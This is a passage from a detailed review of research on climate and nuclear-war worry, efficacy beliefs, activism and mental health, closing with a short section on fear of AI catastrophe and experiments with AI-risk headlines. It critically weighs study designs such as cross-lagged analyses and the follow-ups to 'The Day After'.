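A more informative result from Germany is that belief in individual efficacy was more closely linked with adaptive worry than with less adaptive worry. If people adopted this belief to escape unbearable feelings, one might expect it to be strongest in those whose worry was hardest to live with. The result could still fit motivated control if the belief had already turned some people's harmful worry into a useful kind. Hanss, Ogunbode and colleagues call for experiments and longitudinal studies.

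### Whether the belief softens the effect of worry

People who feel able to help with climate change might worry about it as much as others do but suffer less for it. Ogunbode, Salmela-Aro and colleagues, in *Do neuroticism and efficacy beliefs moderate the relationship between climate change worry*, looked for this effect in 2,452 people, mostly students, from Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Spain. They asked about worry, efficacy beliefs and general wellbeing, and expected worry to be less strongly linked to wellbeing among people who felt more able to help.

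Leaving out the terms for neuroticism, age and gender, their result was

wellbeing = constant − 0.05 × worry + 0.11 × efficacy − 0.00 × (worry × efficacy)

The last term tests whether the drop in wellbeing associated with worry is smaller among people who feel more able to help. Its coefficient would be clearly positive if so, but it was almost exactly zero. People who felt able to help had somewhat better wellbeing, but worry went with about the same small drop in wellbeing whether they felt able to help or not.

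The 0.11 is the most encouraging figure in this part of the literature, because it comes from comparing people with equal worry and similar neuroticism. On average, Denise would be doing slightly better than Martin. But cheerful people may find it easier to believe in their own efforts. The zero doesn't rule out some protection from efficacy. The link between worry and wellbeing was so weak that there was little for efficacy to soften, and a coefficient of up to about 0.02, which would be large beside the −0.05 for worry, would still fit the data.

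Other evidence is mixed. *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?*, which uses a British cohort, also reports little sign that belief in the efficacy of climate action changes the link between concern and later mental health. But *Exploring the relationships between worry about climate change* found, in European Social Survey data on adolescents and young adults, that the link between worry and wellbeing varied with how responsible people felt for reducing climate change. Those who felt more responsible were also happier and more satisfied with their lives. This fits poorly with the responsibility account, though a person can be happy overall and still feel guilty about the climate.

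Feeling able to act may affect what people do about their worry more than how distressed they are. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 44,387 people in 23 countries. The strength of the link between worry about climate change and saving energy at home depended on whether people thought that such efforts would work. That belief can help people act on their worry without making it less unpleasant.

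### People who act

People who do more for the environment tend to be more anxious about it. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) combined 60 results from 20 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24. It reports a total of 34,206 participants, which seems too high given that the largest sample was 2,080 people and the median was 476, so the total may count some people more than once.

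The correlation varies widely around the average. In a new study, the true correlation could plausibly fall between −0.22 and 0.61, so in some settings more anxious people may do less. The link was stronger for public action such as activism (0.36) than for private action such as recycling (0.22), though this gap was smaller among results that adjusted for other characteristics. Of the 60 results, 53 were cross-sectional.

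Activists may score higher than other people on climate anxiety but not on general measures of distress. Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026), in *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action*, compared 151 British environmental activists and volunteers with 90 other people, all aged 16 to 35. When the study began, the activists and volunteers had higher general wellbeing. They also scored higher on a combined measure of distress and impairment from climate change, mostly because they reported more interference with daily life. The two groups did not clearly differ in general symptoms of anxiety and depression.

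So the activists were doing better by one measure and worse by another. Thompson and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income, ethnicity and parents' education, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also recruited the activists through environmental organisations, whose mailing lists and social media are less likely to reach people who burned out and left.

### The study behind much of the advice

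Writers who recommend collective action as a remedy often cite *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 284 American students. The students answered online between October and December 2020, during the pandemic and a presidential election. Schwartz and colleagues report that 28.9% probably had major depression, based on their answers to a screening questionnaire.

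The students answered questions about individual action, such as recycling. They also reported how often they had done 18 collective activities, such as joining a protest or organising a petition, in the year before the pandemic. Schwartz and colleagues then examined whether either kind of action changed the link between climate anxiety and symptoms of depression or general anxiety.

Among students who had taken little collective action, those with more of the emotional and cognitive symptoms of climate anxiety also tended to have more symptoms of depression. This link was weaker among students who had taken more collective action. Individual action made no significant difference to the link. The weaker link does not mean that activists were less anxious about the climate.

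There are several reasons for caution. Schwartz and colleagues ran eight such tests without predicting the results in advance. If nothing were going on and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

The tests were not independent, so this is only a rough guide. The contrast between collective and individual action is also weaker than it looks, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. And one of the five questions about individual action was whether students felt guilty when they wasted energy. The scale therefore counts guilt as action, which makes it poorly suited to testing whether action brings relief.

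Even if the finding is sound, feeling able to make a difference may not explain it. The questionnaires did not ask whether activists felt more able to affect the climate, and some students wrote that their actions seemed insignificant compared with the scale of climate change. Sarah Lowe, one of the researchers, suggested to Medical Xpress (2022) that activists benefit from support and solidarity, because they can talk about their fears with like-minded people. If so, a discussion group that never campaigned might help just as much.

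Each student answered the survey only once, so it cannot show whether action reduces distress, but news reports and later papers cite it as if it could. Public Health Post's *Do More, Worry Less* presents it as showing that community engagement is essential for improving mental health. In Yale Daily News' *Yale researchers find collective activism can be a buffer for ecoanxiety*, Lowe said it provides evidence that collective activism could be a form of treatment. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, a paper on a video intervention, cites it as showing that individual action alone does not reduce distress.

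### Relief, motive or resilience

The evidence on action and distress has three main interpretations. Action may relieve distress, as the usual advice assumes. Distress may prompt action, as when someone joins a campaign because they cannot stop thinking about the coast. Or people who were already resilient may be the ones with the energy to act.

The third reading can produce what looks like a benefit even if action does nothing. Suppose 100 people are equally worried about climate change. Fifty are hardy, with a wellbeing of 7 out of 10, and fifty are fragile, with a wellbeing of 5. If 40 of the hardy people and 10 of the fragile people join a campaign, the average wellbeing of the campaigners is

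(40 × 7 + 10 × 5) / 50 = 6.6

and that of the others is 5.4. Campaigning has not changed anybody's wellbeing. Laelia Benoit, who worked on the American survey, described students who felt "kind of paralyzed" and did nothing or only recycled, which she linked to their distress. If depression keeps people from campaigning, the remaining campaigners will be less depressed whatever campaigning does for them.

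The second and third readings together would explain the results for the British activists. Distress about the climate would have drawn them in, and good general wellbeing would have enabled them to take part. Campaigning could also have made them more distressed about the climate, because campaigners spend so much time reading and talking about it. Taking part may still have brought relief, since it could calm frightened people but leave them more anxious than those who never joined.

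### Whether action is the antidote to anxiety

In cross-sectional studies, people who act on climate change are on average more anxious about it than people who do not. This does not support the common saying that action is the antidote to anxiety, if that means acting makes a person less anxious. It does not refute the saying either, because the studies do not show how anxious people were before they started acting.

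A weaker and more plausible claim is that people who act, or believe they can help, may do somewhat better in general despite their worry. The European students and the British activists fit this description, but the differences in wellbeing were modest, and resilience could explain them. The advice to join a group instead of changing one's own habits relies heavily on the American survey, which is too weak to settle the question.

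The advice could also backfire. In a British panel study, Helminen, Jokela and Elovainio (*Disentangling Climate Worry and Psychological Distress*, 2026) found that people who thought individuals could affect political decisions seemed most vulnerable to distress over climate change. Activists can burn out, and someone too depressed to go to a meeting may feel worse for having failed to follow the advice.

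Reducing emissions or protecting a stretch of coast may be worth doing even if it makes nobody calmer. A doctor could reasonably tell Martin about Denise's campaign as something he might find worthwhile, but could not promise, on this evidence, that joining it would ease his dread.

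## Studies that follow people over time

To test for reverse causation, researchers need to question the same people more than once, but few have done so. Only nine of the 51 studies of young people that Rodney-Wolf and colleagues reviewed followed people over time. The results so far suggest that reverse causation does occur, since distressed people are somewhat more likely to become worried or fatalistic about the climate later. Worry and concern about the climate predict little or no extra distress later. A Finnish study found a stronger link between fear of nuclear war and later symptoms.

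### How a cross-lagged analysis works

Suppose researchers measure climate worry and general distress in 2020 and again in 2021. In a cross-lagged analysis, they predict each of the 2021 scores from both of the 2020 scores:

distress in 2021 = a × distress in 2020 + b × worry in 2020

worry in 2021 = c × worry in 2020 + d × distress in 2020

Researchers call b and d the cross-lagged paths. If b is above zero, then among people who were equally distressed in 2020, those who worried more were more distressed a year later. If d is above zero, then among people who were equally worried in 2020, those who were more distressed worried more a year later. Both paths can be above zero. Researchers usually express them in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. A b of 0.05 would mean people whose worry was one standard deviation higher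 ended up 0.05 standard deviations more distressed.

Suppose Priya and Tom both scored 4 out of 10 for distress in 2020, but Priya scored 8 for worry and Tom scored 3. In 2021, Priya's distress had risen to 6 and Tom's was still 4. If many pairs of people followed this pattern, b would be positive, but that would not by itself show that worry had made people like Priya more distressed.

But perhaps Priya is an anxious person whose distress is usually about 6, and she happened to fill in the first questionnaire during a good week. By 2021 she is back at her usual level. In that case, her temperament explains both her worry and the apparent rise in her distress, and the worry had no effect on her distress.

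This mistake can be large. Suppose that temperament alone produces a correlation of 0.3 between worry and distress, which is about what the meta-analyses of climate anxiety found. Suppose also that distress in one year has a correlation of 0.6 with distress in the next. Temperament doesn't change, so worry in 2020 will have the same correlation of 0.3 with distress in 2021. The analysis would then give

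b = (0.3 − 0.3 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.13

even though worry has no effect at all. The 0.6 is only an assumption, but a false path of this size would be larger than any that the biggest study of climate beliefs has found.

Researchers need at least three rounds of questions to estimate Priya's usual level and look for departures from it. Two rounds produce four scores, which have six correlations among them, and the simple analysis uses all six. It uses four to estimate a, b, c and d, and two to estimate the link between worry and distress within each year, leaving none to estimate stable differences between people.

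The method can also miss harm that began before the study. If climate change had been making Priya miserable since she was at school, her distress score in 2020 would already reflect that, and the analysis would count only later changes.

### Climate beliefs and distress in Britain

Helminen and colleagues carried out the largest analysis of this kind, using repeated surveys of the same British households. It covered 34,318 people, of whom 21,632 had complete answers. In 2012–2014 and again about six years later, in 2018–2020, participants said whether they thought their own actions contribute to climate change, whether it is too late to do anything about it, and whether it will affect people in the UK within 30 years. Both times, they also reported on 12 aspects of general distress over the previous two weeks, such as losing sleep, feeling under strain and feeling worthless.

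These questions measured beliefs, not worry. Someone can agree that her driving contributes to climate change and feel calm about it. She could also disagree, either because she thinks climate change is a hoax or because she has given up her car. Even when Helminen and colleagues compared answers from the same round, the beliefs were barely related to distress, with coefficients between 0.006 and 0.06, so a strong link six years later would have been surprising.

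The three beliefs together explained less than 0.1% of the variation in each later symptom. People who thought their own actions contributed to climate change later lost slightly more sleep (β = 0.017, where β is the path coefficient in standard deviations) and felt slightly more strain (β = 0.012). The result for strain disappeared when the researchers used only complete answers. People who thought it was too late to act felt slightly less strain later (β = −0.016).

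Distress predicted later beliefs somewhat better. The 12 symptoms together explained between 0.1% and 0.5% of the variation in each belief. People who had felt worthless were more likely to believe six years later that it was too late to do anything, which was the strongest single result (0.066) but still a small effect. If answers to that question had a standard deviation of about one point on its five-point scale, a difference of one standard deviation in worthlessness would correspond to a difference of about 0.07 of a point in the answer.

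The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because 12 symptoms will tend to explain more than three beliefs do, even if each symptom is no better a predictor than each belief. But the individual paths from distress to beliefs were also larger on average, which is better evidence that distress predicted beliefs more strongly than the reverse. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, which contradicts both its figures and its discussion.

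Different symptoms were also associated with different beliefs. Feeling worthless was associated with later fatalism and with less belief that climate change would affect the UK. Feeling under strain was associated with later belief in one's own responsibility (0.036) and with less fatalism (−0.032). Worthlessness is a common symptom of depression, and a depressed person may come to see most problems as hopeless. People under strain may be taking on more, including responsibility for the climate. Adding all the symptoms into one score would have partly cancelled out these patterns.

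The problem with Priya applies to all of this. Helminen and colleagues wanted to separate changes within people from stable differences between them, but the survey had asked about climate beliefs only twice. They therefore advise caution, and mention that neuroticism could influence both the beliefs and the distress.

### The unexpected result for political efficacy

Helminen and colleagues also expected gloomy climate beliefs to be worst for people who felt politically powerless. To test this, they used the survey's measures of political efficacy from 2011–2013. For external efficacy, people said whether they agreed that people like them "don't have any say in what the government does" and that officials don't care what they think. For internal efficacy, they said whether they were well qualified to take part in politics and better informed than most.

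The results were the opposite. Among people with high external efficacy, climate beliefs predicted higher levels of nine of the 12 symptoms six years later (path coefficients from 0.014 to 0.026). Among people with low external efficacy, the only belief that predicted any symptoms was that it was too late to act. People who held this belief later felt less strain (−0.022) and more able to face up to their problems (−0.020).

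Internal efficacy showed a similar but less consistent pattern. Among people who felt competent in politics, every link between a climate belief and a later symptom was with more distress. For instance, those who expected climate change to affect the UK later lost more sleep (0.030) and felt unhappier (0.018). Among people who felt less competent, the links were mixed. Believing that it was too late was linked to less strain but to feeling more worthless, while expecting effects in the UK was linked to feeling less worthless.

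If this is right, Denise is more at risk than Martin, as the responsibility account predicts. Helminen and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people with low political efficacy feel shut out of politics altogether and so see climate change differently as a political issue.

The evidence for a difference between the groups is weak, however. Helminen and colleagues did not formally test for one. They correlated all the paths in one group with those in the other, which gave 0.84 for internal efficacy and 0.78 for external efficacy. A value of 1 would mean that the paths ranked in the same order, so the groups had a good deal in common. Some of this similarity arises because each answer predicts the same answer six years later, but the correlations were still 0.79 and 0.71 without those paths.

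The groups also differed in size, from about 8,600 people to about 14,800, and it is easier to find statistically significant results in a larger group. A rough threshold for significance is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of people:

1.96 / √14,800 ≈ 0.016

1.96 / √8,600 ≈ 0.021

Many of the paths in the high-efficacy group might therefore not have been significant in a smaller group, even if they were equally large. The paper defines the groups in two different ways, but their sizes fit the definition that puts everyone at or above the median in the high group, which would tend to make that group larger. Both significant paths in the group with low external efficacy were at least 0.020, as one would expect if that group was among the smaller ones.

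Group size can't explain why fatalism went with *less* distress among people with low external efficacy, but chance could. There were 36 possible paths from the three beliefs to the 12 symptoms, so about two would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone (36 × 0.05 = 1.8), and that group had two. A replication that directly compares the groups would be much more useful than further interpretation of this result. The study doesn't support the idea that political efficacy protects people from distress about the climate, and gives only a hint that it makes distress worse.

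### Concern at 30 and mental health at 32

Unlike the British survey, which asked about beliefs, *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?*, by Daniel Major-Smith, Isaac Halstead and Katie Major-Smith, is about concern. It is the most careful attempt so far to isolate the effect of concern on mental health. The researchers settled their methods and had reviewers approve them before they had access to the mental-health results, so they could not try several analyses and report the most striking one.

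They used a study that has followed people born in and around Bristol in the early 1990s. When these people were about 30, they said how concerned they were about the impact of climate change. They answered questions about wellbeing at 31 and about depression and anxiety at 32. The unadjusted averages were very close:

| Concern at about 30 | Depression at 32 (0 to 30) | Anxiety at 32 (0 to 21) | Wellbeing at 31 (14 to 70) |
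|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all or not very concerned | 8.3 | 5.8 | 45.9 |
| Somewhat concerned | 8.0 | 5.4 | 47.0 |
| Very concerned | 8.6 | 6.0 | 47.1 |

Major-Smith and colleagues then adjusted for earlier mental health, neuroticism at 13, education, income, parents' depression and many other factors, and the differences, already small, almost disappeared. The study shows that concern, which many people feel without any distress, is a poor predictor of later mental health. Because there was so little difference to explain, it doesn't show that earlier distress accounts for the usual correlation between climate *anxiety* and poor mental health.

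The study could have missed a small effect. The researchers calculated that they could expect to detect a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations, or 1.5 points on the depression scale. They had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Missing data was another problem, because only about 420 of the 5,146 people had answered every question needed. The researchers statistically estimated the missing answers from people's other answers. The results from the 420 alone were consistent with the main results but much less precise.

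Major-Smith and colleagues also asked whether people thought their own actions, "however small", would make a difference to climate change. About half said yes. Among people who were very concerned, predicted depression scores were nearly the same for those who believed this (8.61) and those who did not or were unsure (8.45). The belief was associated with a lower score only among people who were not concerned (7.63 against 8.53), and those estimates were too uncertain to mean much.

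People who had done more for the climate were not less depressed either. Among the very concerned, the predicted depression score rose from 7.47 for those who had taken no climate actions to 9.65 for those who had taken 15. More action also went with slightly more anxiety and slightly better wellbeing. The researchers think there is at best weak evidence that action changes the effect of concern. They counted only how many of 17 things people had ever done, such as flying less or eating less meat, and did not measure campaigning with others.

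### Small effects in New Zealand and Europe

In New Zealand, McBride, Hammond and colleagues (2021) used two rounds of an annual national survey in which 13,453 adults rated how far they agreed that they were "deeply concerned about climate change". People who were more concerned were slightly more distressed a year later than their earlier distress would have predicted. Their satisfaction with life did not change, and the results were no different for younger adults.

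Reports of the study by McBride and colleagues emphasized different findings. Scimex's *Climate concern worsens mental health one year later* led with the distress, while Kara-Yakoubian (2022), in *Longitudinal study finds no association between climate concern and life satisfaction*, led with the null result. "Worsens" is too strong. McBride and colleagues say their analysis examines changes within the same individuals, but they had only two rounds of data. According to Kara-Yakoubian, they adjusted for gender and socioeconomic status, which would not remove the effect of an anxious temperament.

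Major-Smith and colleagues compare their results with those of a study of 5,155 people in 11 European countries. Participants said in 2020–2022 how worried they were about climate change, and answered questions about their mental health later in 2022. Those who were very or extremely worried had 1.38 times the odds of moderate or severe anxiety. Their odds of depression (1.10 times) and restless sleep (1.08 times) were not clearly higher.

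The researchers in that study adjusted for age, gender, income, education and similar characteristics, but not for how anxious people already were when they first reported being worried. People who were anxious all along could explain the whole result. Asking about worry first and anxiety later does less to rule out reverse causation than it appears to, because most people who are anxious one year were also anxious the year before.

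The results also differed by country. Very worried people had 2.82 times the odds of anxiety in Italy and twice the odds in Slovenia, while in Belgium they were more likely to have depression and restless sleep. In Portugal, where 64% of people were very or extremely worried, the most of any country, worry had no clear link with any of the three problems. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The Italian sample was small, and the true odds ratio there could plausibly be anywhere from 1.00 to 7.95. With three outcomes in each of 11 countries, one or two of the 33 results would probably be significant by chance. The study found little sign of a link in Britain, which agrees with the Bristol results.

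### Teenagers who were anxious first

A cohort study in Quebec tested the reverse direction more directly, by examining whether teenagers' mental health symptoms predicted later worry about climate change. In *Association of youth climate change worry with present and past mental health*, Vergunst, Prentice and colleagues (2024) analysed data on 1,325 people whose symptoms had been recorded at 15 and 17. At 23, 14% of them were extremely worried about climate change and 15% were not worried at all. Those who had been more anxious as teenagers had about one and a half times the odds of being extremely worried rather than not worried, while those who had been more aggressive and oppositional had about half the odds.

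Anxious teenagers were more likely to be very worried about the climate at 23. This fits reverse causation but doesn't prove it, because the study didn't measure climate worry any earlier. Some of those teenagers may already have been worried about the climate at 15, and that worry could have contributed to their anxiety.

Earlier symptoms don't fully explain the link between climate worry and mental health either. At 23, people who worried more about climate change had more symptoms of anxiety, depression and self-harm, even after Vergunst and colleagues adjusted for symptoms in adolescence. In an earlier conference abstract, *Association of youth climate worry with current and past mental health symptoms* (2023), Vergunst, Prentice and colleagues had concluded that the link was "largely explained by prior mental health". The later paper's conclusion is more cautious, and its results don't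 support so strong a claim. But people may have become anxious between 17 and 23 for reasons unrelated to the climate, and then begun to worry about it.

In *Climate change-related worry among Australian adolescents*, Sciberras and Fernando (2022) grouped 2,244 young people by how their worry about climate change had developed between the ages of 10 and 19. Those who had worried a lot throughout had more symptoms of depression at 18 or 19, but those whose worry had increased over the years did not.

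If learning about climate change made teenagers depressed, we would expect to see depression in those who grew more worried as they learned more. A child who is already very worried at ten and stays that way may well be anxious in general. But constant worry over eight years could also do damage that a few years of growing worry would not. The analysis used depression symptoms from only the last round, so it can't show whether the persistent worriers were already unhappy at the start.

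### Fear of nuclear war and symptoms five years later

Poikolainen and colleagues found a larger effect than any of the climate studies did. Finnish teenagers who had feared nuclear war at least once a week before the Gulf War had about twice the odds of a probable mental disorder in 1995. More than a quarter of the girls and about one in seven of the boys had feared it that often.

The more often pupils had feared nuclear war, the more symptoms they had in 1995. Among those who had feared it less than once a week, 32% later scored high enough to suggest a disorder, more than among the unafraid but less than among the most fearful. After adjustment, their odds of scoring this high were 1.35 times those of the unafraid, but the difference could be due to chance.

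General anxiousness predicted later symptoms more strongly than fear of war did. The most anxious pupils had about four and a half times the odds of the least anxious. Poikolainen and colleagues argue that other differences between pupils are unlikely to explain the result for fear of war, because their adjustments reduced the odds ratio only from 2.27 to 2.01. But the small reduction shows only that the factors they measured explain little of the result, and those factors did not include the pupils' symptoms on the same questionnaire in 1990.

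About 1,500 pupils at ten schools in Helsinki and Jyväskylä answered the first survey, and 47% of them agreed to give their names so that the researchers could contact them again. Those who did were similar to the rest on almost every measure, and 92% of the people eligible for the follow-up answered in 1995. Selection bias is therefore a smaller concern than the lack of a baseline.

It is also unclear why fear of nuclear war in the winter of 1990–91 would still cause symptoms in 1995, when the Cold War was over. A few frightening weeks might have lasting effects on some teenagers, but an underlying vulnerability is a simpler explanation. More recently, Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to have symptoms of depression. But they questioned everyone only once, in March 2022,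 so their study doesn't settle whether the fear causes the symptoms.

### Whether anxiety leads to action, or action to calm

Longitudinal studies can also test whether climate anxiety makes people act and whether acting then calms them. In a doctoral thesis, McLean surveyed 700 adults in Australia and New Zealand regularly over five months. Using a cross-lagged analysis, McLean found that anxiety did not lead to more environmentally friendly behaviour and that such behaviour did not lead to less anxiety.

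This fits the view that the same people tend to be anxious and active without either causing the other. But most people's habits and anxieties change little in five months, which makes effects hard to find. Someone who had joined a campaign years earlier and felt calmer ever since would show no change during the study.

### Why the results differ

The table sets the studies side by side. An odds ratio of 1 means no link.

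| Study | People | Interval | What predicted what | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helminen and colleagues | 34,318 in the UK | About 6 years | Climate beliefs → symptoms | Under 0.1% of variation in each symptom |
| The same | The same | The same | Symptoms → climate beliefs | 0.1% to 0.5% of variation in each belief |
| Major-Smith and colleagues | 5,146 from the Bristol area | 1 to 2 years | Concern → depression, anxiety, wellbeing | No clear effect |
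| McBride and colleagues | 13,453 in New Zealand | 1 year | Concern → distress | Small increase |
| The same | The same | The same | Concern → life satisfaction | No effect |
| The 11-country study | 5,155 in Europe | Up to about 2 years | Worry → anxiety | Odds ratio 1.38 |
| The same | The same | The same | Worry → depression, restless sleep | No clear effect |
| Vergunst and colleagues | 1,325 in Quebec | About 6 years | Teenage anxiety → extreme climate worry | Odds ratio about 1.5 |
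| Sciberras and Fernando | 2,244 in Australia | 8 years | Persistent high worry → depression | More symptoms |
| The same | The same | The same | Increasing worry → depression | No clear link |
| Poikolainen and colleagues | 626 in Finland | About 5 years | Weekly fear of nuclear war → symptoms | Odds ratio about 2 |
| McLean | 700 in Australia and New Zealand | 5 months | Climate anxiety ↔ behaviour | No effect either way |

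Some of the disagreement is only apparent. A study that finds a small effect and a smaller study that finds nothing may both be right. It is possible to convert an odds ratio roughly into standard deviations by multiplying its natural logarithm by √3/π, or about 0.55. The European result for anxiety then becomes

ln(1.38) × 0.55 ≈ 0.18

which is below the 0.25 that the Bristol researchers could reliably detect. The Finnish result becomes about 0.38. If concern about climate change had an effect as large as that, the Bristol study should have found it.

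The studies also measured different states of mind. Agreeing that one's actions contribute to climate change predicted almost nothing, concern predicted little or nothing, and weekly fear of nuclear war predicted the most. Major-Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that only intense fear does harm, and they warn against applying their results to severe climate anxiety. But asking about frequent fear is also more likely than asking about beliefs to identify people who are anxious about everything, so the same pattern could appear even if fear did no harm.

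The results probably also depend on how well the researchers accounted for earlier mental health. Major-Smith and colleagues adjusted for it most thoroughly and found no effect. The European researchers did not adjust for it, and Poikolainen and colleagues had no earlier measure of the symptoms they were trying to predict. Those two studies reported some of the clearest links between worry or fear and later symptoms. This pattern would be expected if existing distress explained much of the link, but with so few studies it could be a coincidence.

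If bad news about the climate upsets people for a fortnight, a study that surveys them again six years later won't detect the effect, however often it recurs. Helminen and colleagues think they may have missed stronger links over shorter periods. Researchers could look for these by asking people about their worry and mood every few days for several months, and comparing each person's bad weeks with their good ones.

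Guilt deserves more attention in longitudinal studies. Of the climate beliefs in the British data, belief in one's own responsibility was most consistently followed by greater distress, though mainly among people without higher education. Helminen and colleagues also cite a Chinese study in which only guilt and one other climate emotion were associated with an increase in mental-health symptoms. Most longitudinal studies have measured concern or worry in general, so they could easily have missed this link.

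### What is missing for AI

These studies all concern climate change or nuclear war, and it is unclear whether anyone has followed people over time to see how fear of an AI catastrophe affects them. The climate change results may be a poor guide to those effects, because many people in the Bristol study had probably known about climate change since childhood, and any effect on their mental health could have occurred long before the researchers asked about it. Many adults have only recently begun to think about catastrophe from AI, and their views may still be changing quickly, which would make it easier to see what happens to people as they become more worried.

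Such a study would need a questionnaire about AI catastrophe, at least three rounds of data collection, and a measure of distress from before people became worried, which researchers can't go back and collect. The cheapest solution would be to add a question about AI to a survey that already records its participants' mental health every year.

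## Experiments with frightening information and with control

An anxious temperament could explain much of the link between worry and distress in surveys and follow-up studies, but it can't easily explain a difference between randomly assigned groups. Experiments suggest that frightening information can make people more afraid of a danger, at least for a few minutes, but its effects on their general mood are less certain. Other experiments show that noise or electric shocks affect people less if they believe they can stop them. It is much less clear that feeling able to influence a global risk brings the same relief.

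### Reading about the climate

*Climate change anxiety, fear, and intention to act* (von Gal, Fabiani and Piccardi, 2024) reports an experiment on how people react to bad news about the climate. Italian volunteers, most of them students, read either a text about archaeology, a text explaining the causes of climate change, or a text explaining both the causes and the likely consequences. Everyone then answered two questions about how much they feared the climate crisis.

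People who read about both the causes and the consequences were more afraid than those who read about archaeology. Overall, the fear scores were about ten times as likely if the texts differed in their effects as if they did not. But people who read only about the causes were about as afraid as those who also read about the consequences, perhaps because they already knew what the causes lead to.

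The texts' effect on general mood was unclear. Before and after reading, the volunteers rated how strongly they felt various emotions, without reference to the climate. For negative emotions, a model with no effect of the texts fitted the data about as well as a model with one. People can apparently become more afraid of the climate crisis without feeling clearly worse in general.

Von Gal and colleagues analysed only 122 of the 265 volunteers. They excluded people with a recent psychiatric disorder, who might have reacted most strongly, and people who had clicked through too fast to have read the text. That left 50 people in the archaeology group and 33 in the consequences group. If people who cared little about the climate were more likely to skim the longer text, those left in the group that read it would have been more fearful from the start. But the groups had similar climate anxiety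 beforehand, which makes this less likely. People with higher climate anxiety reported more fear whichever text they had read, but the climate texts did not seem to affect them more than others.

A more dramatic description of the danger may not make people feel much worse. *Tipping points ahead?* compared descriptions of climate change as a steady process with descriptions of sudden, nonlinear change. Its 381 participants felt about equally negative about climate change whichever description they had read. Their negative feelings averaged 6.30 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, which left little room for them to feel worse.

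All these results depend on self-reports. In *Environmental degradation does not induce cortisol-measured stress in environmentally aware participants*, Gould, Moreau and colleagues (2025) instead measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the saliva of University of Vermont students before and after showing them photographs of lakes. Some students saw water covered in harmful algae, and others saw the same scenes with clean water. Nearly everyone who saw the algae wrote about disgust, worry or panic. Yet among the 161 students with usable samples, average cortisol fell slightly in both groups, with no clear difference between them. The result was the same for students with high climate anxiety.

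Photographs of algae are only mildly frightening, and a student can be disgusted by a lake without thinking about climate change. The researchers also began taking the second cortisol sample after about 12 minutes, but cortisol can take 25 to 30 minutes to peak after some kinds of stress.

Researchers who write frightening messages about the climate usually want to know whether people will act on them. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, an experiment in 63 countries, included a gloomy text meant to stimulate action. Researchers often treat distress as a way to get people to act, which helps explain why so few experiments track it after the session.

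### Viewers of *The Day After*

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* in November 1983. Associations of psychiatrists and paediatricians had warned that the film might harm viewers' mental health, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency had increased its staffing. Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, measured how 37 viewers felt just before and just after the film. They recruited the viewers at a Unitarian church, in a medical-school classroom and at home.

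Viewers' average present anxiety rose from 40.9 before the film to 54.7 straight after it, on a scale from 20 to 80. Depressed and hostile feelings also increased. The viewers who completed another questionnaire 72 hours later were back to roughly where they had started. Their anxiety averaged 43.8 before the film, 55.5 straight after it and 42.2 at the later questionnaire.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. Nineteen people returned the last questionnaire, but their anxiety scores were whole numbers, and averages with these decimals could only come from 12 people. Those 12 had also reacted less strongly to the film. Their anxiety rose by 11.75 points, while the average rise among all 32 people with usable scores before and after the film was 13.83. The rise among the other 20 must therefore have been about

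(32 × 13.83 − 12 × 11.75) / 20 ≈ 15.1

The gap was wider on a checklist of depressed feelings, where scores rose by about 4 points among viewers who completed the follow-up and about 11 points among those who did not. The follow-up may therefore have failed to measure recovery in the most upset viewers.

Daniel and colleagues had no comparison group but compared their results with earlier research on other unpleasant films. A film of accidents in a woodworking shop had raised men's anxiety by 14.0 points on the same scale, compared with 11.2 points for the men who watched *The Day After*. An upsetting film can evidently produce a rise of this size without depicting a global catastrophe. However, the nuclear film increased depressed feelings more than a film about a slaughterhouse had.

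*Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) surveyed a random sample of parents by telephone the night after the broadcast. The film had not been very upsetting overall, but older children had found it more upsetting than younger ones. The researchers had predicted this age difference because young children respond mainly to what they see, while older ones can better understand what it means. The finding is some of the more direct evidence for the awareness pathway, since it suggests that the idea of nuclear war was upsetting as well as the pictures. But parents had to judge their children's feelings, and teenagers may have watched more of the film.

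Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought survival in a nuclear war was less likely and had less desire to survive one. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent nuclear war, and reacted to the idea of it more passively. But they were more likely to intend to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

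Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute partly to the publicity. Almost nobody in the country could serve as an unexposed comparison. The publicity was also information about nuclear war, so the results don't show that information had no effect. Other events may also have affected the results, such as the Soviet Union walking out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

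### Headlines and arguments about AI

Experiments on AI have mostly measured what people think about its risks, not how they feel. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some groups read five news headlines with short introductions about how AI might cause a catastrophe, others about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about benefits. A comparison group saw no headlines.

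In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's range. The rise was similar in the third experiment, at 0.25 points. When people in that experiment used a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

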